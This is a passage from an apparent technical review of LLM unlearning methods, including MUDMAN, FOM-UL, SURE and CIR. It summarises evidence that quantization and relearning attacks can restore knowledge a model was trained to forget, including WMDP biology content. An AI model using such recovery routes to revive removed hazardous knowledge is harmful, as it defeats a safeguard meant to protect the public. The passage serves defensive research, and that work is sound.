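The problem persists with newer methods. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that rounding to 4 bits raised one of SimNPO's memorization scores on MUSE from 0 to 71.3. The same paper found that RMU's scores fell on all four forget measures, whereas Zhang, Wang and colleagues had seen RMU's verbatim recall of Harry Potter rise from 14.2 to 50.5. In *DurableUn* (2026), gradient difference forgot best of seven methods on TOFU at full precision but was the most fragile under simulated 4-bit rounding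 of LoRA weights. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes LoRA as a way to make unlearning survive rounding, but the *DurableUn* result is a reason for caution.

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, tested a mask of whole layers. Their method, FOM-UL, divides the length of each layer's forget gradient by that of its retain gradient. It trains the layers with the highest ratios and adds more only if the model hasn't forgotten enough. These are its scores for verbatim memorization on TOFU's world facts with Llama-3.2-1B, on a scale from 0 to 10 where lower is better:

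| Method | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, full update | 2.06 | 3.12 | 3.68 |
| NPO with SURE | 1.60 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| FOM-UL | 1.24 | 2.04 | 2.44 |

At 4 bits, FOM-UL and SURE scored almost the same, and both did better than the full update. FOM-UL had the lowest score before rounding, but rounding to 4 bits nearly doubled it, while SURE's score rose 51% and the full update's rose 79%. FOM-UL's advantage at 4 bits therefore comes from stronger forgetting before rounding, not from greater resistance to it. Ranjan and colleagues also added a loss that pushes the model away from its original outputs, so the effect of the layer mask alone is unknown.

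### Blocking updates that harm the retain set

MUDMAN changes its mask at every step to avoid damage to retained knowledge. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, allow a weight to change only if its gradients for unlearning and retention have the same sign:

$$g_{\text{final},i} = \begin{cases} g_{u,i} & \text{if } \operatorname{sign}(g_{u,i}) = \operatorname{sign}(g_{r,i})\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

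Here $g_u$ is the gradient of the unlearning loss and $g_r$ is a running average of retain gradients. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the retain loss by about $-\eta\sum_i g_{r,i}\,g_{\text{final},i}$. Every nonzero product in the sum is positive, so the retain loss falls.

In the earlier example of four weights, MUDMAN's rule lets A and B change and blocks C, whose gradients have opposite signs. It also blocks D, whose retain gradient is exactly zero, although changing D would be harmless. Exact zeros should be rare in a real model. The rule lets about half of the weights change at each step.

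MUDMAN also uses meta-learning. It trains a copy of the model on the forget set and computes the unlearning gradient from that copy, so that unlearning can target knowledge that further training would revive. Finally, it rescales the gradient to a constant length, because gradients shrink as unlearning proceeds.

Sondej and colleagues tested the method on three models with 14 million to about 1 billion parameters, unlearning either Python code or biology text. They ended every run with a fixed amount of relearning and measured how much of the forgetting remained. They ran a separate search of hundreds of trials for each version of the method and rejected runs that raised the retain loss by more than 0.05.

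MUDMAN outperformed TAR, an earlier method based on meta-learning, by 40%. Removing parts of MUDMAN one at a time showed that the mask accounted for most of the improvement, including on WMDP's biology questions, where the loss in MMLU accuracy was limited to 1 percentage point. Removing meta-learning or the rescaling usually reduced performance less than removing the mask, and in some setups made no significant difference.

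This is better evidence for a mask than SURE's results, because the researchers retuned the method after removing the mask and compared versions under the same limit on damage. But they did not test updating a random half of the weights at each step, so it is unclear how much the signs matter. The mask may also work by letting the model forget more before it reaches the damage limit, without making a given amount of forgetting harder to reverse.

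The relearning stage used the same kind of text as the forget set and did not test recovery of separate facts. Sondej and colleagues acknowledge that this test can't show whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to recover.

Their choice of weights gives another reason for doubt. They got the best results by training only the matrices that control the activations of MLP neurons. They suggest that this can switch neurons off, and that these neurons are then hard to reactivate by relearning because inactive neurons receive no gradient. If so, the value vectors could still hold the knowledge. Training the matrix that contains these vectors damaged retained performance so much that they recommend against it.

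A forget gradient computed only once, on the original model, worked about as well as meta-learning at first but became outdated as unlearning continued. A mask based on the original model's gradients could become outdated in the same way.

### Damage that relearning can repair

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) suggests why avoiding damage to the model might make forgetting last. Sondej and Yang applied the same relearning attack after each of 50 unlearning runs. Forgetting that occurred before the retain loss had risen by 0.1% survived the attack, but the attack usually reversed any later forgetting.

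Their explanation is that unlearning often breaks general knowledge that many facts depend on. Unlearning that Paris is the capital of France also weakened the model's memory that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly, judging by the similarity of the updates. An attacker who trains the model on other capitals could repair this general knowledge and bring back the fact about Paris too. A mask that prevents the shared damage could make forgetting more durable even if it doesn't find the weights that store the fact.

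Masking individual weights is not a very precise way to limit the damage unlearning causes. Each weight's gradient combines an output gradient with an input activation, so damage tends to run along whole rows and columns. In one example, about the capital of France, masking rows and columns instead of single weights cut the ratio of damage to useful forgetting from 33% to 5%.

Sondej and Yang go further and remove common directions from the activations and gradients before computing each update. They tested this on WMDP by retraining the unlearned model on 80% of the facts and measuring accuracy on the other 20%. Their method reduced accuracy after this attack more than 30 times as much as the best competing method did. It also uses a different loss, so the filtering alone may not explain the gain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) supports the general idea, finding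 that relearning easily reverses changes along the dominant directions of a model's representations, while changes along minor directions last longer.

None of these relearning experiments compares a fixed saliency mask, a random mask and a full update under the same loss. On LACUNA, the oracle mask leaked less than other methods after further training, but those methods used different losses. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) shows that the form of an update can matter even without a mask. It compared ordinary updates with updates that account for the structure of each weight matrix, then trained the unlearned models on a tenth of the forget set. The structured updates left less extractable text under every unlearning loss tested, and with NPO the result stayed close to that of a model trained only on the retain set. The two kinds of update used different optimizers, AdamW and SOAP, so a fair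 test of masks would also need to keep the optimizer fixed.
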